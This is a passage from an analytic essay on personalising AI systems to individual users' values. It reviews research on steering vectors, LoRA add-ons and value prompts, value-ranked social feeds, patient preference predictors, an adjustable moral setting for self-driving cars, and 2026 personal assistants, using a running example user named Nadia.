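The last route changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that it learned in training. Storing an altered copy of a large model for every user would be very expensive, so developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) gives the formula. A layer normally multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. The adapted layer computes *Wx* + *BAx*, and training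 changes only the matrices *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. *B* could be 4,096 by 16 and *A* 16 by 4,096, which makes 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many.

Giving each person a separate add-on takes more storage as the number of users grows. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) calculates the storage for 1,024 users. Two methods that keep a large add-on for each person would need 18.09 and 22.47 gigabytes, or about 18 and 22 megabytes per person. A method that shares most of the trained parts between users would need 0.15 gigabytes. Each private add-on also normally needs its own training run. Some developers avoid this with a hypernetwork, a second network that generates the add-on from the user's data. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) applies the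 idea to models that run on the user's device.

An add-on trained on Nadia's history would be the hardest of these for her to check. It could have learned her spelling mistakes along with her values. A developer can remove the whole add-on, but removing one mistaken idea about her is much harder.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh avoid most of these problems by training add-ons for values instead of people. They made one steering vector and one add-on for each of the 19 Schwartz values, and all users share them. The only thing the system has to store about Nadia is her profile. She could see that the security add-on was on, even though she couldn't read the add-on itself.

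### Selecting the values that matter

Poole and Jahanbakhsh used these tools to compare prompting, steering and add-ons. They expected a model to do better with the few values at stake in a question than with the user's entire profile. In their system, a language model first rates the relevance of each of the 19 values to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then multiplies each rating by the user's centred PVQ score for that value and selects the two values with the highest products.

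Suppose Nadia asks whether to leave her secure job to start a business:

| Value | Her centred score | Relevance to the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | +1.00 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Independence of action | +0.67 | 1 | +0.67 |
| Caring | +0.33 | 0.5 | +0.17 |
| Achievement | −0.67 | 1 | −0.67 |

All her other values have a relevance of 0, so their products are 0 too. The system selects personal security and independence of action.

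The prompt then describes the two selected values as very important to the user, defines them, and requests a recommendation consistent with them. It also lists as lower priorities up to two relevant values that the user ranks below average (here, achievement). If the system uses steering or add-ons, it also applies the two matching vectors or add-ons.

This selection doesn't settle Nadia's question, because security is a reason to stay and independence is a reason to leave. She scored higher on security, but the prompt omits the scores and describes both values as strong. The experiment's instructions also required a clear recommendation in two to four sentences, so the model would have to choose between her top two values with little basis for the choice.

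If caring had been fully relevant, the choice between it and independence would have depended on the one-point difference in Nadia's questionnaire answers. The formula also fails when a question involves only values that she ranks below average. Their products are all negative, so irrelevant values, whose product is 0, score highest. A working system needs an extra step to exclude irrelevant values.

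### What the experiment found

Language models wrote 1,501 scenarios for the study. In each one, a person asks for advice about a situation in which two values from different groups conflict. The researchers used most of the scenarios as training examples for the vectors and add-ons, and kept 132 for the final test. The 152 value profiles came from real people in a representative sample of 959 Americans. The researchers picked eight profiles for each top value, choosing profiles that were as different from one another as possible.

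The researchers mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained the add-ons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the model more likely to write something like the better one, in this case the one that expressed the value being trained. They then generated 20,064 replies with each method of personalisation, one for every combination of test scenario and profile.

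Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each reply expressed each value, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers compared these ratings with the user's profile using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They counted only the values relevant to the scenario. For Nadia's question, these are security, independence, caring and achievement, in her order. If a reply scored 5 for security, 4 for independence, 3 for achievement and 2 for caring, only the last two would be swapped, and the correlation would be 0.8.

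GPT-4o also judged, from 1 to 5, how well each reply's reasoning supported its advice.

| What the model received | Rank correlation with profile | Judged logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile as text | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values as text | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering vectors only | 0.336 | 3.46 |
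| Add-ons only | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Selected values as text, plus steering vectors | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values as text, plus add-ons | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Without personalisation, the correlation was above zero, probably because ordinary advice reflects priorities many people share. Demographic facts made almost no difference. Giving the model the full profile more than doubled the correlation, and selecting two values raised it further.

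The selection may explain only part of the improvement in that last step. When the researchers removed the lower-priority values from the prompt in a smaller test, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about what the full profile achieved. Stating what the user cares less about therefore seems to help a great deal. The wording also differed, as the full-profile text would describe Nadia's +0.67 for independence as a moderate priority, whereas the selected-values text calls it a strong one.

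On another small model, Qwen3-8B, text plus add-ons again scored highest, at 0.593, but the selected values as text alone came close, at 0.541. Add-ons alone scored 0.249, less than the full profile as text (0.399). Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that Qwen follows explicit instructions better, which leaves less for the other methods to add. If that's right, text alone may be enough for current models, which follow instructions far better than either small model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger model on which the researchers could test only prompts, scored 0.214 with the full profile and 0.354 with selected values.

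GPT-4o's logic scores fell as personalisation got stronger, from 4.00 to 3.41 for the most effective method. Fifty-two people who judged some of the same replies gave scores that fell less, from 4.10 to 3.88. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4o marked replies down partly for the values in them. But the human judges barely agreed with one another (kappa = 0.10), so their averages are only mildly reassuring. They also judged no replies produced with steering vectors, which had the lowest scores.

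An example in the study suggests that some of the decline is real. A user is choosing between a funded six-month residency to make a series about street vendors and staying to keep organising medication deliveries for three older neighbours and help with a sister's newborn twins. The user ranks achievement and independence high. The model recommended staying when it had no profile or only demographic facts, but recommended the residency with every value-based method. When it used both text and steering vectors, it seems to have mixed up the two options. It warned that "staying with the residency" could mean missing the chance to create something important, then recommended the residency.

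The reply that used only the selected values reads better but has a worse fault. The user had said that finding replacements would be a scramble and that some small but real harms could result, yet the reply states that arrangements seem to be in place for the neighbours. Personalisation is supposed to give more weight to ambition for this user, but here it also changed a fact the user needed in order to decide. The user could easily miss this mistake, since advice that matches a person's values is probably more persuasive to them.

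Personalisation also worked better for people whose top value was universal concern than for those whose top value concerned themselves. On Qwen, with text and add-ons combined, the correlation was 0.68 for universal concern, 0.52 for dominance and 0.47 for achievement. On Gemini, with selected values, it was 0.42 for universal concern and 0.29 for personal security, which is Nadia's top value.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that models are cautious and considerate by default, and that this makes self-interested priorities harder to express. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 language models' answers to value questions with survey answers from about 95,000 people. The models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range, which is evidence of a strong default. However, the type of person they most resembled scored high on power as well as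 on stimulation and self-direction, which doesn't fit a purely considerate default.

### How much the correlations show

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also asked 51 people to rate, from 1 to 6, the values in replies written with and without the selected-values prompt. With the prompt, the average rating for the targeted values rose by only 0.19 points, from about 4.44 to about 4.62, and ratings of the other values hardly changed. The prompt therefore affected the targeted values, but a reader would struggle to notice the difference.

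The same prompt nearly tripled the correlation on the automatic measure. Both results can be true because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. If an ordinary reply to Nadia scored 4.4 for caring and 4.3 for security, an extra 0.2 for security would reverse their order and improve the correlation considerably, though the reply might still contain much the same advice.

The researchers chose prompting for this check because it was the weakest of their three main methods, and because fine-tuning could have changed the style of the replies in ways that influenced the readers. Add-ons may well produce a more visible change, but no readers rated the values in those replies, so the 0.522 depends entirely on GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

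A correlation based on a model's grades shows that the grader found roughly the intended emphasis in the text. The grader's ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with those of human readers, so they reflect something that people also see. They could still be too high. The prompt defines the selected values, and the grader has its own definitions of values, so a reply could score well by paraphrasing the definitions. Instructing the grader to ignore the names of values only partly solves this. GPT-4o also wrote the full-length replies used to train the add-ons, so the add-ons may have learned a way of expressing values that a related model recognises especially easily.

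Kim and colleagues give a more general reason for caution, which is that models often disagree about whether a text supports or opposes a value. When several models rated the same texts from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to +10 (strongly supports it), their ratings had opposite signs in 48% of cases. When the models ranked the texts against each other instead, opposite signs fell to 29% of cases, and the results agreed better with human labels. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used direct ratings, but they at least used the same grader for every method.

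The correlation also doesn't measure whether Nadia would find the advice useful or recognise herself in it. The researchers deliberately didn't ask users this, because people might confuse a reply that fits their values with one that is simply well written. That's a fair reason, but it means the study measures agreement with a questionnaire, including the questionnaire's errors. If Nadia's score for security is too high, a reply that matches her profile perfectly will give security too much weight.

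### Training on survey answers

A developer could skip the conversion into prompts and train a model directly on questionnaire answers. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tried this with three small models and 594 statements about the ten original Schwartz values. Each model rated how much each statement motivated it, from 1 to 6. To weaken a model's security value, for example, the researchers trained an add-on to make the model rate every security statement 1 while keeping its other ratings unchanged.

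The researchers then tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, a friend asks for a large loan and the writer, who only recently got out of debt, refuses. A model that gives less weight to security should become more likely to blame the writer.

The training lowered survey ratings of new statements about the targeted value by 2.26 to 2.57 points, while ratings for other values moved much less. The effect on the verdicts was smaller. On the researchers' measure, the average shift in the expected direction was 5.1%, 10.6% and 18.5% for the three models. This measure counts probability twice if it moves from one verdict to the opposite one, so even the largest figure corresponds to about nine percentage points moving straight from "not in the wrong" to "in the wrong".

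After training, the models rated conformity lower, but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues noticed that most of the conformity statements were about restraint and following rules, while statements for other values more often described doing something. When they rewrote the conformity statements in more active language, all three models' verdicts moved in the right direction. Rewriting the statements for other values in terms of restraint weakened their effect. A model trained on Nadia's answers could therefore learn some of her values better than others because of how the questions were worded.

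The method was also much better at weakening values than at strengthening them, probably because the models already rated most values highly. The researchers changed one value at a time, but matching a model to all of a person's values would mean changing many at once, strengthening some and weakening others.

In this study, DPO and activation steering had almost no effect, although DPO produced the best add-ons for Poole and Jahanbakhsh. The training material probably explains much of the difference. Nie and colleagues gave DPO pairs of survey statements, while the more successful add-ons were trained on full replies to people asking for advice. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh first tried short examples, they got brief replies that ignored the trade-offs. A questionnaire that measures Nadia's values well may still be poor material for teaching a model to advise her.

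### Setting the strength of a value

In the selected-values prompt, a value is either a priority or not. Kim and colleagues tested whether models can follow instructions on a finer scale, from −2 (the person strongly rejects the value) to +2 (the person strongly values it). They tested ten models on 32 values with 500 questions, and measured each reply by ranking it against texts of known strength.

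The models differed greatly. Grok-4, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a long way in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly moved on values such as benevolence, even at −2. In one example, Claude declined to play someone who rejects the well-being of people close to them, because this could normalise harmful attitudes. The same profile can therefore lead to more personalisation in one product than in another, and a person whose values clash with a model's defaults may get very little personalisation.

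When the researchers combined two compatible values, their effects roughly added up, but when the values were opposed, the models tended to follow one at the expense of the other. When they set five values at once, whichever one had a +2 dominated. Security and independence are both marked as strong for Nadia, so when she asks about her job, she could easily get a confident case for one of them instead of help in weighing the two.

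Kim and colleagues also tried steering vectors on Qwen3-32B, but the vectors gave only limited control, even at the most effective settings. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that vectors alone did almost as well as the selected-values prompt on Llama but much worse on Qwen3-8B. The two studies used different models and different measures, so it's hard to tell how well steering works in general.

### Personalising from a few quick choices

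Watson and colleagues started from the more practical problem that people don't finish questionnaires. Their first version was a long survey, which few users completed. Their second was a friendly chat, which about 20% of users abandoned after a few exchanges. In the third, users choose one statement from each of about ten pairs. One pair, for example, contrasts accepting sarcastic humour in almost any context with preferring sincere, empathetic language. Each choice moves the user's position on a known dimension.

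Twenty people tried it and usually finished within three minutes. For several of them, the researchers also collected two or three texts the person liked and two or three they disliked, and calculated a steering vector from the difference. Participants then saw text that GPT-2 or LLaMA-7B had written with and without a vector. Between 70% and 85% felt the vector brought the style or tone closer to what they had asked for.

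This is an encouraging demonstration, but the sample was tiny, the models are very old, and the result concerns style. A system that learns whether Nadia likes sarcasm learns how she prefers to converse, but little about what guides her life. Watson and colleagues estimate that about 80% of users' requests for a chatbot to rewrite something are about formality or length. A company could satisfy most of those requests without assessing anyone's values.

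Their most useful idea for value profiles may be a way to make steering vectors easier to inspect. They link each vector to an entry in a map of the user's priorities, such as "prefers honesty over politeness in direct messages". Nadia could read and challenge the entry without understanding the numbers behind it, and the map could alert her when two entries conflict. The few participants who tried the map liked seeing how the system weighed their priorities, but it took too much time for casual use. The researchers also found that a model's general safety training sometimes overrode a personal vector, so the system may not always act on an entry the user can read.

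### Whether a value can be in a machine

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) argue in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* that values can't be "in" or "embedded" in a machine. Values are abstract and have social meanings that people dispute and reinterpret over time, whereas code is a fixed series of ones and zeros. On their view, people attribute values to a system because of its effects, which come from the code together with the people and institutions around it.

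One example is an algorithm that distributed job advertisements on a social network. It showed a gender-neutral advertisement for science and engineering jobs to fewer women than men. Nobody had programmed it to prefer men, and a search of its code would have found no gender bias. Advertisers of consumer goods bid more to reach young women, so showing them job advertisements cost more, and those advertisements lost more of the auctions.

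Another example is Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes the values that designers embed in a technology from the values it realises in use. On this account, Iron Dome could embed the value of defending Israeli lives and realise it by stopping missiles. Johnson and Verdicchio consider a case where attackers find a tactic that gets through. The system then protects people less well, although its code has not changed. If the value was in the code, it should still be there. Van de Poel could answer that it is, and that only its realisation has failed. Johnson and Verdicchio would reply that the embedded value then explains very little.

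Zhang and colleagues come close to the opposite position. They conclude that language models do have values, which they define as a stable structure of preferences behind a model's judgements in many contexts. They base this on the finding that a model's answers vary with the wording of a question but keep returning to the same region. This doesn't really refute the objection, since Johnson and Verdicchio could accept that models have stable tendencies and deny that a tendency is a value. Johnson and Verdicchio also allow that engineers may agree among themselves to say that a line of code represents a value, but they object that such language misleads everybody else into thinking that better code would be enough.

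The system stores an estimate of how much Nadia cares about security and uses it to choose a reply. It can personalise replies this way without having that value itself, so "embedded assessment" describes this better than "embedded values".

The objection still matters for testing. Suppose the assistant's emphasis on security leads Nadia to stay in her job, and six months later her employer starts laying people off. The profile, the prompt and the model are unchanged, but the same advice now puts her security at risk. A grader that looked only at the text would still give the reply a high mark for security. Testing whether the system serves what she values would require looking at what happens to her when she follows its advice, and none of these experiments did that.

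## Personalising a narrow system

A narrow system can do only a few things, so it should be fairly easy to work out what happens when it gets a person's values wrong. We can check this against a social media feed, a program that predicts what an unconscious patient would want, and a self-driving car with a moral setting. In each case it matters what the designers assess, what the system can change, who suffers from a mistake, and whether anyone can notice and undo it.

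### A feed ranked by values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested their feed ranker in two experiments with American users of X. In the first, 141 people filled in the PVQ and let a browser extension collect posts from their feeds. They then compared two unlabelled feeds side by side. One kept X's usual order, which mostly favours posts that people are likely to click on, like or share. The other sorted the same pool of roughly 270 posts by a single value that the participant had rated highly. Each feed showed only its top 20 posts, and participants said which one contained more content reflecting that value. They did this four times, each with a different value.

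They chose correctly in 76.1% of the comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Fifty-two of the 141 got all four right, compared with about nine if everyone had guessed. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring, but only 69.4% for personal security and 62.0% for independence of action, Nadia's top two values. The researchers suggest that some values are harder to understand, and that X's usual ranking already favours values such as independence, so sorting a feed by them changes it less.

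In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Moving even more sliders made little difference. A feed that mixes several values is probably just harder to judge, but this also makes faults harder to notice. If Nadia sets six sliders and a software error reverses one of them, she may well miss it, since people who had moved several sliders mistook X's feed for their own nearly four times in ten.

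Both experiments tested whether a user's settings visibly change the feed. Each lasted a single session, so they don't show whether people would still want such a feed after a month.

The ranker also affects which posts people see, even though it only reorders them. More than nine in ten posts in the pool fell below the top 20, so someone who stops reading after 20 posts will never see them. For the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order had almost no relation to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06.

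The sliders can't express everything Nadia might want from a feed. A post scores 0 on caring whether it is cruel or just has nothing to do with caring, so she can ask for more kindness but not for less cruelty. There is no slider for accuracy, so an invented story about a kind neighbour could still score 6 on caring. There is no slider for a balance of viewpoints either. Young adults who curated an ideal feed in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) cared about both.

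### Different readings of the same post

A value-ranked feed depends on estimates of what Nadia values and of which values each post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge the values in posts. They had 1,079 Americans each rate 30 posts, drawn from 5,211 real posts on X, from 0 to 6 on all 19 values. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed universal concern and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

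The researchers measured agreement by comparing how two sets of ratings ordered the 19 values within a post.

| What they compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained GPT-4o, adjusted to the person | 0.334 |

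For the last row, each person answered 25 extra questions about how strongly a given post reflected a given value. The researchers chose these questions because an earlier group of 51 people had disagreed about them in informative ways. A standard statistical method then combined the person's answers with the trained model's scores to predict how that person would rate a new post.

Personalised measurement did best, but most of the improvement came from training the shared model. That model beat another person's ratings by 0.093, and the personal adjustment added another 0.040. A company with a limited budget should probably improve its shared measurement first.

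All of these correlations are low, partly because most posts score 0 on most values, so a one-point difference can move a value past many others in the ranking. Disagreements about single posts may also matter less across a whole feed. Caring was among the values people disagreed about most, yet participants in the feed experiment easily recognised feeds sorted by it. The 20 most caring posts out of 270 are probably fairly clear examples.

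Readers' own values seem to affect which values they see in a post. For eight of the 19 values, including personal security and achievement, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to find it there. Nadia may therefore see security in posts where the ranker detects none, and conclude that it is ignoring her settings.

Most mistakes in a feed do her little harm. She gets some dull posts and moves a slider. She is less likely to notice missing posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that people could end up seeing only posts that reinforce their views. They suggest capping how far users can push a value in their feed, at a certain percentile of what the whole population sees.

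The order of posts in a feed can also affect users' attitudes and feelings. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a field experiment with 9,386 social media users, in which changing the ranking affected political polarisation and how people felt about their time on the platform. Those rankings were not personalised by values.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues. Moving people from a chronological feed to X's own ranking made their political opinions more conservative, but moving people the other way had no comparable effect. This is partly because people who saw X's ranking began following conservative activists and kept following them after the switch. Nadia could reset her sliders in seconds and still have the accounts and opinions she picked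 up before the reset.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) starts with the case of S, a married woman of 26. Her heart stops, and lack of oxygen severely damages her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. Her doctors ask the family whether to continue. She left no written instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

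Where people put a high value on individual choice, the usual rule is that relatives should choose as the patient would have chosen, which ethicists call substituted judgement. According to Earp and colleagues, when no treatment is clearly better on medical grounds, relatives' predictions are only slightly more accurate than chance, even under ideal research conditions. Many relatives also find the responsibility very distressing.

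*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a *patient preference predictor* to 2007 and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with formally proposing it in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances and the treatments they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model would then use similar people's answers to estimate what a patient would choose. Critics objected that this fails to respect S, because the prediction would rest on facts about other young women and might have nothing to do with her own reasons.

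Earp and colleagues responded by proposing the *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4. They would train a language model on material by or about S, such as her emails, medical records and, ideally, answers she had given, while well, to questions about treatment. The family could then use the model to predict what she would want, how strongly, and how much say she would give her relatives. The P4 might indicate that S would accept tube feeding even if the survey-based predictor indicated that most women like her would refuse it.

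A Schwartz profile would be far too coarse for this. If Nadia were the patient, her high score for personal security could be a reason to keep treating her, and her high score for independence could be a reason to stop.

**How accurate the predictions are.** Georg Starke and Ralf Jox criticised the P4, then helped build their own predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes how their team used survey data on 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on information likely to be in health records, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

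The best accuracy was 70.6%, so the prediction was wrong for about three people in ten. The result supports the older, impersonal kind of predictor at least as much as the P4, because a model with only demographic data predicted more accurately than the partners did. None of the three was a language model trained on one person's writing.

Language models may not be the best tool for predicting a person's decisions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict individual people's decisions about who should receive a kidney. Examples of a person's earlier decisions barely improved the models' predictions. The examples did contain useful information, because a small neural network trained on the same 20 reached about 82% accuracy in one version of the task. However, the language models were only given the examples in a prompt, whereas Earp and colleagues want to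 train the model on the patient's data.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) replies to the team's critics and cites a more hopeful result. Other researchers interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and used the interviews to simulate their survey answers. The simulations scored about 85%, and Earp and colleagues write that this accuracy would be much better than most relatives manage. But the score is the share of answers the simulations matched, divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have matched only 68% of their answers.

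The National University of Singapore (NUS), where Earp works, has since built a prototype. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and the system, but gives no sample size.

The philosopher Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. Their example is a patient who would have refused an intravenous drug because of a morbid fear of needles, although the drug fits her deeper values. This answer is sensible, but it makes a P4 harder to test. Researchers usually test a predictor by asking healthy people what they would want in an imagined situation. If a P4 correctly discounted the patient's fear, its prediction would differ from what she said, and a test based on stated choices would count that as an error.

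For real patients, there is often no way to check whether a prediction was right. S may die or never recover, and if she does recover, the illness may have changed what she wants. A family that followed a wrong prediction could believe for the rest of their lives that it was right.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a P4 would add little, whether or not S's emails contain real evidence about what treatment she would want. If they do, her family can read the emails, which give more context than a model's summary. If they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what people in general want.

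The dilemma is strong where the evidence is a single clear statement. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that cites an email in which a man said, after his friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that. A search tool could find that email without predicting anything. An intermediate case, where thousands of messages each contain a faint hint and no relative could weigh them all, is harder for Marchegiani. A model might do better there, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

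Earp and colleagues want relatives and doctors to remain responsible for the decision and to treat the P4's answer as one more piece of evidence. Critics doubt that they would treat it that way. A tired family might find a definite answer hard to resist, and a husband who disagreed with it might feel he had to prove the computer wrong. Another critic, Sharadin, points out that even the politeness of a prompt can change a language model's output, so the P4's answer could depend on who typed the question.

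The most promising use of the P4 may be one that Ballantyne and Style suggested in their response to the original proposal. It would draft a person's written instructions while she was still well, and she would correct them. This would also help with the problem that few people write such instructions, despite decades of campaigns. The instructions wouldn't cover every situation, but S would at least have had a chance to find the mistakes herself.

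### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) explores letting passengers choose how a self-driving car should act in a crash where someone is bound to be harmed. The passenger would set a knob to one of several moral approaches, and the manufacturer would offer this choice and make sure the car carries it out. Others had argued that manufacturers should program in a rule for choosing which lives to sacrifice.

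A simple version of the knob could set a number by which the car multiplies the risk to its passenger. The car would then add the risk to everybody else and pick the manoeuvre with the lowest total. At 1, all lives count equally, while at 2 the passenger's life counts double.

Suppose Nadia is alone in the car and a pedestrian steps out. If the car brakes in a straight line, the pedestrian has a 50% chance of dying and Nadia is safe. If it swerves into a wall, Nadia has a 30% chance of dying and the pedestrian is safe. With the knob at 1, braking counts as 0.50 and swerving as 0.30, so the car swerves. With the knob at 2, Nadia's risk counts double, which raises swerving to 0.60, so the car brakes. Turning the knob from 1 to 2 raises the chance that somebody dies from 30% to 50% and moves all of the risk from Nadia to the pedestrian.

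The obvious objection is that the pedestrian never agreed to Nadia's choice, gets nothing from it, and can't see it from the pavement. The person who sets a feed's weights also has to read the result, whereas the knob lets Nadia make herself safer by putting someone else's life at risk.

Nadia would be choosing calmly, perhaps months in advance, and the car would apply her choice to every pedestrian it met. A defender could compare this to drivers protecting themselves by instinct, which we don't usually call murder, but an instinctive turn of the wheel takes a fraction of a second.

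A better reply is that a factory setting also imposes risks on pedestrians who never chose it, so lack of consent can't be the whole objection. But a common setting applies the same rule to everyone, and pedestrians can press lawmakers to change it, whereas a personal setting lets one party to the collision decide for both.

Personal settings could also leave car owners worse off. If Nadia is equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian in this crash, her chance of dying in it is 15% (half of 30%) when every car is set to 1, and 25% (half of 50%) when every car is set to 2. Yet whatever other owners do, she is safer as a passenger with her own knob at 2. Every owner has this reason to turn the knob up, and together they make the streets more dangerous. People who walk everywhere face the extra danger without getting any of the protection.

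The objection is much weaker if Nadia sets the knob to 0.5, because she then accepts more risk herself to spare strangers, and it is hard to see why a manufacturer should stop her. But her father might be in the passenger seat, and the setting would put him at more risk too. The knob would avoid most of the problem if it only let people count themselves no more than strangers, and only with the agreement of everyone in the car.

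Owners would also have little chance to discover that they had set the knob wrongly. Nadia sees the effect of her feed settings every day, but most owners would never have the kind of crash in which the knob affects what the car does. She could misunderstand the setting for ten years and find out only in such a crash. Correcting it afterwards would be easy but would not help the pedestrian.

### What narrowness limits

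A narrow system can do only a limited range of things with a profile. Even if Nadia's feed ranker had her values entirely backwards, it could not spend her savings or write to her brother. Its designers can list the possible outputs in advance and test how each one depends on the profile.

A narrow system also has to extrapolate less from what it has learned about her, because its designers know what question it will face and can ask her about it directly. A hospital can ask a healthy patient about tube feeding, and a carmaker can show a buyer what each setting would do in a simulated crash. A P4 would lose this advantage if it relied on old emails about holidays and work, because it would still answer a narrow question but would have to infer the answer from a very different part of her life.

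A decision can be serious even when a system has few possible outputs. The choice about S has only two main options, and one of them ends her life. Mistakes may also be irreversible or go unnoticed.

A narrow system can also harm people other than the person whose values it follows. The knob is the clearest case, but a wrong prediction about S would affect her husband and parents too, and a feed that makes its user more hostile to political opponents affects the people she argues with.

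Designers of a narrow system do know in advance which decision is dangerous. A hospital knows when it is about to consult a P4, so it can require a doctor and a relative to review the answer. A carmaker can block the settings that put strangers at greater risk. Nadia's general assistant could make an equally serious decision while sorting her email, where nobody had thought to put a check.

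## Personalising a general system

Assistants much like Nadia's went on sale in 2026. They act through a person's own accounts, which is the mildest degree of strong personalisation. An agent could go further and make deals for Nadia with other people's agents, though this is mostly a proposal so far. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, could go further still and try to serve the values she would hold after ideal reflection, but this is speculation. Each of these systems has to guess more about her than the one before, and its wrong guesses can have larger effects.

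### Assistants that act through a person's accounts

OpenAI calls its assistants dots. It launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive plans, and on December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. In *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Forlini (2026) reports that a dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), each dot also has its own computer in the cloud, keeps working between conversations and can text its user with updates.

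Meta launched a rival called Muse in the same month. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that Muse also runs on its own computer in the cloud, and that people message it in its app or in WhatsApp. Meta promises that Muse will help people with their goals, and lets each person decide how much access to give it.

Both companies describe their products in language that suggests values. Dots "learn what matters to you", according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, and Meta (2026) writes that Muse "remembers what matters to a person". Their examples are more modest. A dot notices that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. Muse plans a dinner party and remembers which foods each friend can't eat.

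Most of the information OpenAI describes storing is of this kind. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT's memory learns "preferences, projects, and constraints". The Decoder reports that ChatGPT keeps written summaries on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel, and uses them, for example, to plan a trip around a user's liking for wildlife photography and quiet restaurants. The help articles in OpenAI's *ChatGPT* collection explain how to adjust the system's warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and use of emoji, but none has a title about assessing values. OpenAI wrote these descriptions for ChatGPT as a whole, and dots may store more.

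Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* analysed 12,112 memory entries from 766 users and found that most were mundane preferences or facts about work. Some were much more sensitive, including medical details, financial distress and information about other people. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember things like health details unless the user asks it to, so some of these users may have asked.

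Neither company describes anything like the PVQ, and most of what they say they store is preferences and facts. However, an assistant can assess a person's values without storing the assessment. OpenAI suggests having a dot look for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. Suppose Nadia's memory summary says that she wants an apartment under $1,400 near her work, and the dot finds one for $1,100 with no right to renew the lease. To decide whether to show it to her, the model has to estimate how much she cares about security, and it may make that estimate during the task without ever writing it down.

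This makes the estimate hard to correct. OpenAI lets users edit ChatGPT's memory summary and see some of the sources behind a reply, but warns that the summary may leave out details that the memory can draw on. Muse's users can tell it to forget specific things, according to Fast Company Middle East. Nadia could use these controls to delete "wants to live near work", but not to delete a guess about security that isn't listed anywhere.

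She could also supply the assessment herself by writing "family comes before career" in her instructions to a dot. Products in 2026 can already apply such a sentence to a person's calendar, savings and messages, whether or not their makers designed them to handle values.

### Agents that negotiate with other agents

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls a dot "an extension of you". A year earlier, Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* used almost the same words for a more ambitious proposal, that everyone have a "personal advocate", an agent that bargains for its owner with other people's agents. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

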